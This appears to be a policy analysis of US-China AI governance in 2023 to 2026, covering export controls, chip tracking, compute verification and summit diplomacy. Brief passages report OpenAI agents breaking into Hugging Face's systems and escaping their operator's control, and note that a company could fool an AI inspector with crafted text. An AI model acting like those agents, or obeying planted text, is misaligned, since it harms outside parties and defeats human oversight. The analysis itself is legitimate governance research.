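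The United States may be able to achieve much of what a treaty would by acting alone. About 72 per cent of the world's AI compute is on its soil. Chinese-designed chips made up less than 5 per cent of the compute sold by the end of 2025, so export rules give Washington some control over nearly all the rest. *America First* notes that the case for global coordination rests on the fear that China would otherwise overtake the United States. If China can't, American law may be enough to set the pace of frontier AI development, and it is much faster than a treaty.

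The US government has shown it can restrain American companies. According to Parekh, in June 2026 it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted access to OpenAI's. Lifland and colleagues now propose starting with domestic regulation and extending it internationally, although their earlier plan put international coordination first.

Export rules also work best while buyers have no alternative. Heim noted for RAND that a shortage of compute limits China's ability to sell AI services and chips abroad. A country that wanted to escape American rules would therefore struggle to find another supplier.

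Domestic rules are weaker against open models. Once a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights, the US government can stop American cloud companies from offering the model, but it can't recall the copies or stop people from removing the model's safeguards.

Falling costs are a further problem. Suppose that a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today and that, as IFP suggests, training becomes ten times more efficient each year:

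| Years from now | Operations needed | H100s needed to train it in five months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10,000 |
| 1 | 10²⁵ | 1,000 |
| 2 | 10²⁴ | 100 |

The November 2026 rule on rented chips applies above the equivalent of about 760 H100s. After 13 months, a Chinese company could train this model in a data centre too small to need a licence. If efficiency improved only threefold a year, it would have to wait about 28 months.

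American rules could therefore delay the spread of a dangerous capability but not prevent it. The delay is valuable if governments use it. IFP expected Chinese organisations to have a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of 2026, so in August about four months remained to fix vulnerable software. By slowing frontier development, domestic rules would also delay the first appearance of a dangerous capability.

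Outside evaluators could tell American officials whether OpenAI was obeying a limit on the speed of AI development, but they would do less to reassure China, because Beijing would have to take Washington's word for it. A later president could also drop the limit, just as the Trump administration abandoned the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule.

That rule also shows why other countries might object. It exempted 18 close partners from limits on how many advanced chips a country could import. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were exempt, so the rule divided the EU's single market, and the United States did not need any European government's consent to do this. The European Commission protested that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

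Some of these countries could bargain for a say. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argue that not even the United States can build the world's AI infrastructure alone, because it needs other democracies' land, electricity and capital. The Netherlands and South Korea also control parts of the chip supply chain. IFP recommends that countries with national AI institutes develop common guidelines before seeking wider adoption. A country with no institute, no large data centres and no place in the supply chain would have little to bargain with, and would have to accept American rules for a technology whose risks it shares.

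## Whether chips can be counted well enough to check an agreement

Before accepting a limit on AI development, each side would want to know that the other has no large stock of hidden chips and that it uses its declared chips as promised. Neither check is much use without the other. Even a perfect count of the chips doesn't show whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions, and inspectors who could see everything at the declared data centres would still miss a training run at an undeclared one.

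### What a hidden stock could do

Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025, 660,000 H100-equivalents, gives an idea of how large a hidden stock could be. Suppose that China left all of them out of its declaration and used them for one training run. An H100 is rated at 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers. At 40 per cent of that speed, 30 days of work would come to:

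660,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 2.59 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 7 × 10²⁶ operations

This is about 1.4 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4, ten times that of GPT-5 and 160 times that of Kimi K2 Thinking. Using 8-bit numbers would double it. The largest models of late 2026 may have used more compute, since Colossus 2 alone could do 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations in the same month.

The calculation gives an upper limit, because the smuggled chips belong to many owners who bought them in small lots and use them for other things. But a government that wanted to cheat could match GPT-5's training compute in a month with a tenth of them.

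Declaring the smuggled chips would not settle the matter either. If China declared 660,000, American officials could not tell from present estimates whether that was all of them or whether another 940,000 were missing, because the interval extends to 1.6 million. How much this matters depends on the cap:

| Cap on one training run (operations) | Time for 660,000 H100-equivalents to reach it | Time for 1.6 million |
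|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 4 days | 2 days |
| 10²⁷ | 44 days | 18 days |
| 10²⁸ | 15 months | 6 months |
| 10²⁹ | 12 years | 5 years |

Present estimates are therefore far too uncertain to support a cap of 10²⁶ or 10²⁷, and 10²⁸ is borderline. The error would hardly matter for a cap of 10²⁹, but Colossus 2 would need more than five years to reach it, so that cap would restrain nobody at present.

The error would matter less under a limit on national totals. If the United States has 36 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and China has 5 million, another 940,000 in China would change the ratio from about seven to one to six to one. Under a complete pause, even 660,000 hidden chips would be serious, because they would give China enough compute for a secret frontier developer slightly larger than SpaceXAI was at the end of 2025, while everyone else had paused.

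### Registries and the Chip Security Act

A registry would replace these estimates with a list of chips and their owners. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to make sure chipmakers know their customers, and to build a registry from the chipmakers' records. Inspectors could then visit a data centre, count the chips and compare their unique identifiers with the list, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes.

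The registry would have to be extremely accurate to support a low cap. A developer with 10,000 H100-equivalents could reach 10²⁶ operations in about ten months using 16-bit numbers, or five using 8-bit ones. If the world has 50 million H100-equivalents, those 10,000 are only 0.02 per cent of the total. For a cap of 10²⁸, inspectors would be looking for a million, or 2 per cent, which is a much more realistic margin of error.

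A registry that began with new chips would miss those already sold. At the current rate of growth, those chips would make up only about 6 per cent of the world total after three years, but they could still be enough to exceed a fixed cap.

Registries also go out of date when chips move. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* compares ways to make chips report where they are, and finds timing signals the most promising. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a message, the chip replies with proof of its identity, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A chip in Beijing couldn't pass for one in Kuala Lumpur, because a round trip from a server in Kuala Lumpur would take more than 40 milliseconds. The Heritage Foundation's *The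 AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* notes that an operator can only add delay, so tampering makes a chip seem farther away.

Location verification is close to ready. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration on H100s, and AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* says Nvidia would need only a firmware update and that fewer than 500 servers could cover the world. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is accurate enough to show whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of two neighbouring data centres it is in.

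The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, could make such checks compulsory. The original bill would also have required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. A House committee passed a revised version in March 2026. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that this version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" and let the department choose the kind. The department could choose location signals or settle for "periodic on-site audits". Rehman objects that audits need to be random or at very short notice, because operators could otherwise move chips before the inspectors arrived.

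On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which includes chip tracking and a licence requirement for remote access, according to Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026). Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026) reports that the text draws on the Chip Security Act. The House had not yet voted on the bill.

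The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that they could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require specialist cloud companies outside the United States to use its own tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence. *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Nvidia will also send inspectors to customers' sites.

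Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 chips. Nvidia had sold 7 million H100s, H200s and Blackwells outside China by October 2025, so the tool covers at most about 1.5 per cent of Nvidia's recent chips. It relies on signed reports, which work only on Blackwell and newer models and which a well-resourced adversary might be able to fake.

The Chip Security Act would do more to catch smugglers than to verify a treaty. It applies to chips exported or transferred abroad, so China could not use it to check chips in the United States. It would also not cover Huawei's chips or any smuggled chips that stay where they are. If a chip stops responding, officials would learn that it may be missing, but not where it went.

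### Looking for undeclared data centres

Hidden chips still need electricity. At the ratio of power to compute in OpenAI's data centres, 660,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 720 megawatts. A single site of that size would be hard to hide from satellites. But China could spread the chips over 72 sites of 10 megawatts each, and SemiAnalysis tracks more than 1,000 data centres there. The chips would use about 3 per cent of China's data centre power. The 10,000 H100s that could break a cap of 10²⁶ operations would need only about 11 megawatts.

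Satellite images can show whether a large site such as Huawei's in Horinger is running, but not what its chips are computing. Epoch AI's public inventory covers less than half of the world's AI compute.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes combining satellite and infrared images with inspections of suspect sites and records from suppliers, since data centres need many specialised parts besides chips. Inspectors could also visit buildings during construction to look for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear plants. A data centre that was underwater or otherwise well concealed would still be hard to find. At a declared site, inspectors could compare the power the site draws with the power its listed chips should use, which would help reveal extra chips.

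Intelligence agencies can look for purchases, staff and communications that satellites miss. IFP wants American agencies to track foreign compute as they track nuclear material, and expects them to play a large role if governments reach a deal before better tools are ready. But a government that accuses another of hiding a data centre may be unable to prove it without exposing a source, and other countries may not believe the accusation.

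### Checking what declared chips are doing

IFP describes four ways to check how a data centre uses its chips: power meters, security features inside the chips, spot checks that repeat some of the work, and AI inspectors. None is mature, and barely 50 people in the world work on the technical side of AI verification.

Power meters have the most experimental support. During training, many chips repeat the same cycle of calculations together, and each cycle leaves a pattern in the power they draw. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured a single H200 and, without needing the operator's cooperation, could tell training from inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models their classifier had not seen before.

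A data centre with thousands of chips is a harder case. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted that no published study had measured how often a power-based system would mistake other work for training. By October, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) had produced figures for simulated data centres in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. Their method tracks the repeating power pattern of training as its speed drifts. It caught at least 96 per cent of training runs that the operator did not try to hide, with false alarms in 1 per cent of cases.

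Only one of the eight evasion strategies tested worked. The operator varied the amount of work in each cycle so much that the method missed training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, though over a full day it still detected at least 87 per cent of these runs. In small-scale tests, an operator using this strategy needed roughly two to four times as much compute to get an equally good model. A meter could therefore increase the compute needed to cheat even where it failed to prevent cheating.

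Measuring the amount of hidden work is much harder than recognising training. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), by the same three researchers, calculated how much hidden computation a power reading cannot rule out, as a fraction of the declared machine's capacity. On Nvidia A100s the worst case was 116 per cent, meaning the meter could miss more work than the machine's entire declared capacity. An operator who matched the energy use of hidden and declared work could hide at least 41 per cent. If inspectors could also repeat the declared work under known conditions, the fraction fell to 5.9 per cent at best. At a site the size of Colossus 2, that would still be 87,000 H100-equivalents, enough to reach 10²⁶ operations in about a month.

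Spot checks work like tax audits. If 1 per cent of a data centre's jobs broke the agreement, repeating 100 jobs chosen at random would catch at least one violation 63 per cent of the time, and repeating 300 would do so 95 per cent of the time:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

Checking selected jobs works only if inspectors have a complete list to choose from. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) therefore proposes devices that record a cluster's network traffic for later checks. So far the design is only schematic.

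The other two methods are meant to answer questions without revealing secrets. AI chips can already report some properties of the code they run, but chipmakers would have to improve these features a great deal. Cryptographic proofs can show that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model or the answer, but they are far too slow for frontier models. An AI inspector would read a company's confidential records, report only whether it had kept the agreement, and then lose its memory of them. The company might be able to trick the inspector with carefully written text in those records.

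An agreement to pace AI development would need more than a test that separates training from inference. An AI agent designing the next model uses the same kind of chips in much the same way as one answering a customer, so inspectors can't tell from power use which work is being done. IFP suggests that some rules, such as allowing a form of training only if it makes models safer, may be impossible to verify even in principle.

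To speed things up, IFP proposes a government and industry consortium to build test clusters, reward teams that cheat without being caught, and then build a fully verifiable data centre. It expects that to take several pilot projects. A government that wants a reliable agreement now would probably have to accept large-scale inspections or shut data centres down.

### Where concentration helps and where it fails

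The concentration of AI compute makes verification much easier than it would be for ordinary computers. Inspectors who had TSMC's records could start with a nearly complete count of leading AI chips, and many of those chips are in sites too large to hide.

China's separate supply chain is the main exception. The estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differ by about 400,000 H100-equivalents, nearly two-thirds of the median smuggling estimate. TSMC's records may not be enough even for the chips it made, because Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million of them through front companies, according to CSIS.

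American export controls also give Chinese companies a reason to hide the American chips they have. An agreement could reduce this problem by letting China declare smuggled chips without penalties for the buyers or sellers. Washington would presumably dislike this, but it would learn more about where the chips are.

Rented compute complicates both checks. A location signal from a chip in Malaysia doesn't show whether a Chinese developer is using the chip. Cloud companies know more about their customers, but a developer could divide a training run among several companies. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) cites an argument by Seferis and Fist that inspectors could detect this if they could identify training on each server. The paper tests a classifier for that purpose against operators who try to evade it. Unlike a registry of the largest sites, such monitoring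 would have to cover many small providers.

Better algorithms gradually undermine all of these methods. As training becomes more efficient, governments would have to keep lowering the cap, and inspectors would have to find ever smaller clusters.

### American chips and foreign inspectors

Beijing has little reason to trust checks built into American chips. Chinese officials have already warned Nvidia about tracking features and possible backdoors, according to Vietnam Star. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported that Nvidia responded to American calls for remote shutdown features by saying its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". The Chip Security Act explicitly does not require a kill switch, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*. But Foster wants a stricter law under which advanced GPUs would need a licence to operate. A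 Chinese company that bought chips with a harmless location check might worry about what a later firmware update would add.

Chips in the United States raise a different problem for China. Even if they reported every training run accurately, Beijing would have to rely on hardware that an American company designed. Washington would have the same problem with Huawei's chips. This is a good reason to put the checks in meters and network devices outside the chips, which both sides could help design and take apart. IFP admits that American involvement could make foreign governments trust the technology less, but thinks developing it quickly matters more. That makes sense for agreements among American companies, but having a device early is of little use for an agreement with China if Beijing won't accept it.

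American companies would have their own reasons to resist inspectors. An inspector who learned how a frontier developer trains its models could take home knowledge worth billions of dollars, and monitoring equipment gives hackers new ways to get in. IFP notes that a data centre can't be both as verifiable and as secure as possible. Amodei has offered outside evaluators employee-like access, but that is very different from admitting inspectors whom Beijing trusts.

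The Chemical Weapons Convention is a partial precedent. Its inspectors visit private American chemical plants, although American law stops them from sending samples abroad for analysis. AI companies might accept similar visits if inspectors could count chips and read meters but never see the models. About 72 per cent of the world's AI compute is in the United States, so most of the inspections would take place there.

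## What governments have done: AI diplomacy from 2023 to 2026

Governments have not yet had to solve these verification problems, because almost all their agreements on AI are voluntary. The main exception is a European convention on AI and human rights, which barely affects the training of frontier models. The United States and China have both signed several declarations, but neither has accepted an international limit on its compute or research.

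### Four summits

| Summit | Who endorsed its main statement | Who did not | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | – | No |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, including the United States | China | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China | The United States and Britain | No |
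| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | – | No |

The Bletchley Declaration warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". On the second day of the summit, the United States, Britain and a small group of partners agreed with leading companies that governments should help test new models before release. China had signed the declaration but took no part in this agreement.

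The strongest promises at any of the four summits came from companies. In Seoul, 16 developers, including China's Zhipu, promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. They also agreed to publish their plans before the Paris summit, but several missed the deadline, and nobody could penalise them.

In Paris, Vice-President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and the United States refused to sign a statement calling for inclusive and sustainable AI. Britain also refused, but for nearly the opposite reason, complaining that the statement said too little about national security and about how global governance would work in practice.

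The United States again signed a declaration in New Delhi, though Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, repeated there that it rejected global governance of AI. The declaration had no concrete obligations and mostly endorsed voluntary projects, so the American signature is weak evidence that the US position has changed.

### The European convention and the United Nations

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Its parties must ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty covers public authorities but lets each party decide how to deal with private companies, and it exempts national security. It sets no limit on training and does not provide for data centre inspections. The Biden administration signed it alongside Britain and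 the EU, but the United States has not ratified it. China has not signed it.

The United States and China still supported each other's AI proposals at the United Nations in 2024. The General Assembly adopted two nonbinding resolutions by consensus, an American one in March on safe and trustworthy AI and a Chinese one in July on helping poorer countries build AI capacity.

In August 2025 the Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with the first meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel summarises evidence on non-military AI and can't tell governments what to do. In September Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay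 voted against.

The United States may have opposed the panel because it objected to the venue. It has one vote of 193 in the General Assembly, however many chips it has, and it can use its advantages much more easily in talks with one country at a time. Fear of losing its lead can't explain the opposition, because a panel that can only write reports would have placed almost no limits on the United States.

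### China's rival organisation and its own export controls

China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025, three days after the Trump administration issued an AI plan that promised to export American technology to allies and counter Chinese influence in international bodies. The Chinese plan gave the UN a central role and called for shared infrastructure, open-source models and common safety standards. Premier Li Qiang also proposed a world AI cooperation organisation headquartered in Shanghai.

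Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that China launched the organisation in July 2026 with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. China presented it to developing countries as a way to share AI rather than let a few American companies dominate it. The offer requires fairly little of China, because its developers already publish most of their models. Members gain access to technology, and China gains votes and customers without giving up any compute.

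China's own trade policy has since become more restrictive. On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access to them through websites or apps. The draft exempts technology that is already public and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

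The draft weakens China's complaint about American controls, but it could also make an agreement easier to carry out. If the two governments decided to keep a dangerous kind of model from spreading, China would need a legal way to stop its companies from releasing one. A licensing system could serve that purpose if officials were willing to refuse licences for open models too.

### From Geneva to Beijing

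President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed at a meeting in California in November 2023 that their governments should discuss the risks of AI. Officials met in Geneva the following May. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. They held no second round before Biden left office. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), a Carnegie commentary, says these dialogues "ended in failure".

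Biden and Xi did reach one understanding, in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was a political statement with no means of verification. The United States had already made a similar commitment with Britain and France in 2022, and neither government was known to want a computer to make that decision. The statement was easy to accept because both sides already intended to do what it said, and it was unrelated to which country had more chips.

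AI returned to the agenda when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had just shown how quickly a model could find serious flaws in software, and the Treasury was working with the largest American banks to fix the flaws in their systems. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol of best practices to keep criminals and terrorists from exploiting the most powerful models. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that Bessent attributed Beijing's interest in guardrails to the American lead and did not think there would be talks if China were ahead.

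The official record of the visit contained much less about AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists aircraft, soybeans, beef and rare earths, but not AI. China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the two leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.

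China had its own reasons to talk. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* suggests that Beijing feared American companies would develop powerful hacking tools, deny them to China and leave Chinese networks exposed. If so, the American lead in models had made China more willing to discuss misuse and crisis communication. Each side could also learn about the other's capabilities from such talks. Former American officials made this case to Washington in July, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026).

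### The September agreement

The first dialogue took place in September, as part of the eighth round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent, who led the American side of those talks, proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security.

Trump publicly took a harder line that week. He told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of his meeting with Xi in Washington, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", and that China agreed. Xi then stood beside him and called for AI to remain under human control.

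The two governments nevertheless established a regular dialogue and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the texts they published, which are almost identical except that the American one says "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese one says "AI". The White House said the leaders had agreed on the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

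More importantly, neither text defines an incident or says how quickly a government must report one. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers and the company noticed first, Washington could use the channel to alert Beijing, but the published wording wouldn't oblige it to. The channel resembles the first hotline between Washington and Moscow, which the two governments set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. That hotline reduced the danger of misunderstanding without requiring either side to give up any missiles.

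### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the next summit to advance the dialogue. He wanted the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would have gone further than the incident channel, because it concerns what developers do before an incident.

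Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the annual summit of Pacific economies. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that "humans should always be involved" in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying this had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries.

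The Chinese account is vaguer. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) carries the official report. In it, Xi calls for coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to stay under human control, and Trump calls for more cooperation on "super intelligence". The report mentions no agreement on military decisions. The leaders may have reached one in conversation that only the Americans chose to publicise, or Bessent may have made a general remark by Xi sound more specific than it was.

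Even Bessent's version of the commitment leaves open whether a human would approve a single target, a list of a thousand or a whole campaign. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the commitment will work. A rival would also find it very hard to check whether an officer had considered an AI system's recommendation or just approved it.

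The commitment is still broader than the one made in Lima, since it covers all major military operations and not only nuclear weapons. It is also a change from February 2026, when 35 of the 85 countries at a conference in Spain endorsed principles for military AI but the United States and China both declined. The two governments seem more willing to make such promises to each other than to sign a text that smaller countries helped to write.

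Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration on the same day, covering nuclear risks, fuel supplies and UN reform. It did not cover AI, according to the summary in Croucher's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026). Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

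### Chips beside the table

Chip controls have accompanied these talks from the start, but the two governments have not publicly traded them for limits on AI. During the Beijing summit in May, Reuters reported that Washington had cleared around ten Chinese companies to buy the H200. Bessent said he knew nothing about it and that the Commerce Department made such decisions. Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September.

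By contrast, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington published the rule restricting the chips that Chinese companies can rent abroad. Rhodium Group describes this as Bessent taking over a Commerce Department policy, so the official responsible for the AI dialogue was also largely responsible for the new restrictions. After the summit, Bessent said that Trump had taken a "very firm line" and that the H200 remained the best chip China could buy.

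Bessent evidently saw no conflict between talking about risks and tightening controls. Beijing did not break off the talks, but its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. China's suspension of its ban on exporting the electronics metals gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was also due to end later that month. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) quotes the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero as saying that Chinese officials blamed the new rule on divisions inside the administration. That view would give them a reason to stay close to Trump personally and wait for a better offer.

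So far, the United States and China have kept their most valuable bargaining material out of the AI dialogue. Neither has offered to trade American chips for Chinese restraint. IFP wants a more ambitious dialogue that includes joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and preparations for verification, but neither government has said it will do this.

### Trump for and against guardrails

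Trump's statements that autumn make it hard to say what the American position is:

- On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press (September 2026).
- On 4 October he announced a task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, as the Washington Examiner (October 2026) reported.
- In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (November 2026).
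- On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026). He also said that day that he and Xi agreed guardrails were good.

He seems to have become more willing to admit that AI is risky, but not much more willing to regulate it. These statements are consistent if "guardrails" means measures like hotlines and human approval of military strikes, which don't slow American companies. They would be much harder to reconcile with a cap on training. A Chinese negotiator would also have to consider whether a promise made in November would still hold in the spring.

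### What the developers have proposed

The heads of American AI companies have asked for far more than their government has. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI addressed the Security Council on 23 September. Amodei suggested starting with rules that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build systems to verify one another's commitments, and finally a global system for alerts. Altman called for fast, shared reporting of incidents, and said OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again.

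On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing it had adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) reports that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

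Such a limit needs a measure of ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each step, assigns a probability to the fragment that actually comes next:

Perplexity = 1 ÷ (geometric mean of those probabilities)

If the mean is one in ten, the perplexity is 10, as if the model were choosing among ten equally likely fragments. A better model with a mean of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Models with lower perplexity have generally been more capable, and an inspector could measure perplexity on a secret text in a few minutes without learning how the company trained the model.

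Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push laboratories towards reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks instead of predicting text, so it can make the model much better at programming or hacking while hardly changing its perplexity. A company could also deliberately train a model to do badly at predicting the kind of text the inspector uses. These are serious objections to using perplexity alone, though an agreement could combine it with tests of dangerous skills.

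A limit on model ability would stop American companies first, because they have the best models, and Chinese companies would reach it some months later. The American lead in models would shrink or disappear, but the United States would keep its lead in chips and could use them to serve users or do safety research. China might find this easier to accept than a freeze on compute. Washington would probably find it harder, unless American companies could move beyond each limit before their rivals reached it.

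The developers don't speak for the whole industry. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told the Security Council that the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries was a bigger danger than powerful AI. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that summer, the safeguards on closed American models kept his staff from using those models to defend the company, so they turned to an open Chinese model. Roytburg also points out that a few well-funded companies can most easily afford extensive testing and verification.

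### What states with little compute want

Countries other than the United States and China have a combined share of about 18 per cent of the world's AI compute. Most of their governments have asked for access to AI more urgently than for limits on it.

Some governments have sought wider access to AI through the UN, where Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a global fund of about $3 billion to help developing countries with skills, data and affordable computing. Anthropic spends more than that on compute in a month. In New Delhi, India obtained a charter on spreading access to AI resources, but it is voluntary and does not guarantee anyone chips.

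China's new organisation gives these countries another option. Pakistan, one of its founding members, told the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". This objection is a problem for anyone who hopes to use American export controls as the basis for a training limit. A government that has never had many advanced chips may see little difference between a rule that keeps them from dangerous users and one that keeps them from everyone except rich countries.

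Richer middle powers have bargained directly with Washington. In May 2025, the United Arab Emirates secured American support for its 5-gigawatt campus by promising to guard against the diversion of American technology and to invest in data centres in the United States. The Emirates and India later joined Pax Silica, an American-led coalition for secure supplies of chips and minerals. Members hope for better access to American technology, but the coalition's declaration is not binding, and an American president could change the export licensing rules.

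Other countries have tried to gain influence by working together. Prime Minister Mark Carney said in January 2026 that Canada was working with other democracies so that they would not have to choose "between hegemons and hyperscalers". Canada, Japan, Kenya, the EU and five other members had already formed a network of AI safety institutes with the United States in November 2024. The institutes can test models together and compare methods, which makes them useful to an agreement even without much compute. But they depend on American companies for access to the models, and the network does not include China.

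The middle powers' demands for access could conflict with any deal between the United States and China. If the two countries capped training runs at a level they had already passed, everyone else would have to stay behind them. A deal that gave other countries reliable use of existing models in return for joining might satisfy more of them, and the United States could provide that access relatively easily because it has most of the chips needed to run those models.

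### Has American willingness followed the lead?

The American lead in compute has grown during almost this entire period, measured by ownership and, more recently, by location too. American willingness to cooperate fell sharply in 2025 and partly recovered in 2026, so the size of the lead can't explain these changes by itself.

Party politics explains the fall much better. In November 2024 the United States reached the nuclear understanding with China, and three months later it refused to sign a mild statement in Paris. The compute gap hardly changed in between, but Trump had replaced Biden as president. DeepSeek's surprisingly strong model, released in January 2025, may also have hardened attitudes, but Trump had promised to repeal Biden's order on AI safety months earlier, during the campaign.

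The same president was in office during the recovery, so it needs another explanation, and AI incidents are a plausible one. Bessent's protocol in May responded to the hacking skills that Mythos had revealed, and the incident channel followed a summer in which OpenAI lost control of some of its agents. But Trump called the risks a hoax after those events, so they seem to have persuaded the Treasury sooner than the president.

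Trade explains much of the timing and form of the talks. The first AI dialogue was part of a trade round, and Trump and Xi had scheduled four meetings in 2026. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Both leaders therefore needed results to announce, and a promise about human control is easier to make than a concession on tariffs or chips. Trump's party had also just lost the midterm elections, after a campaign in which anger about data centres played a part.

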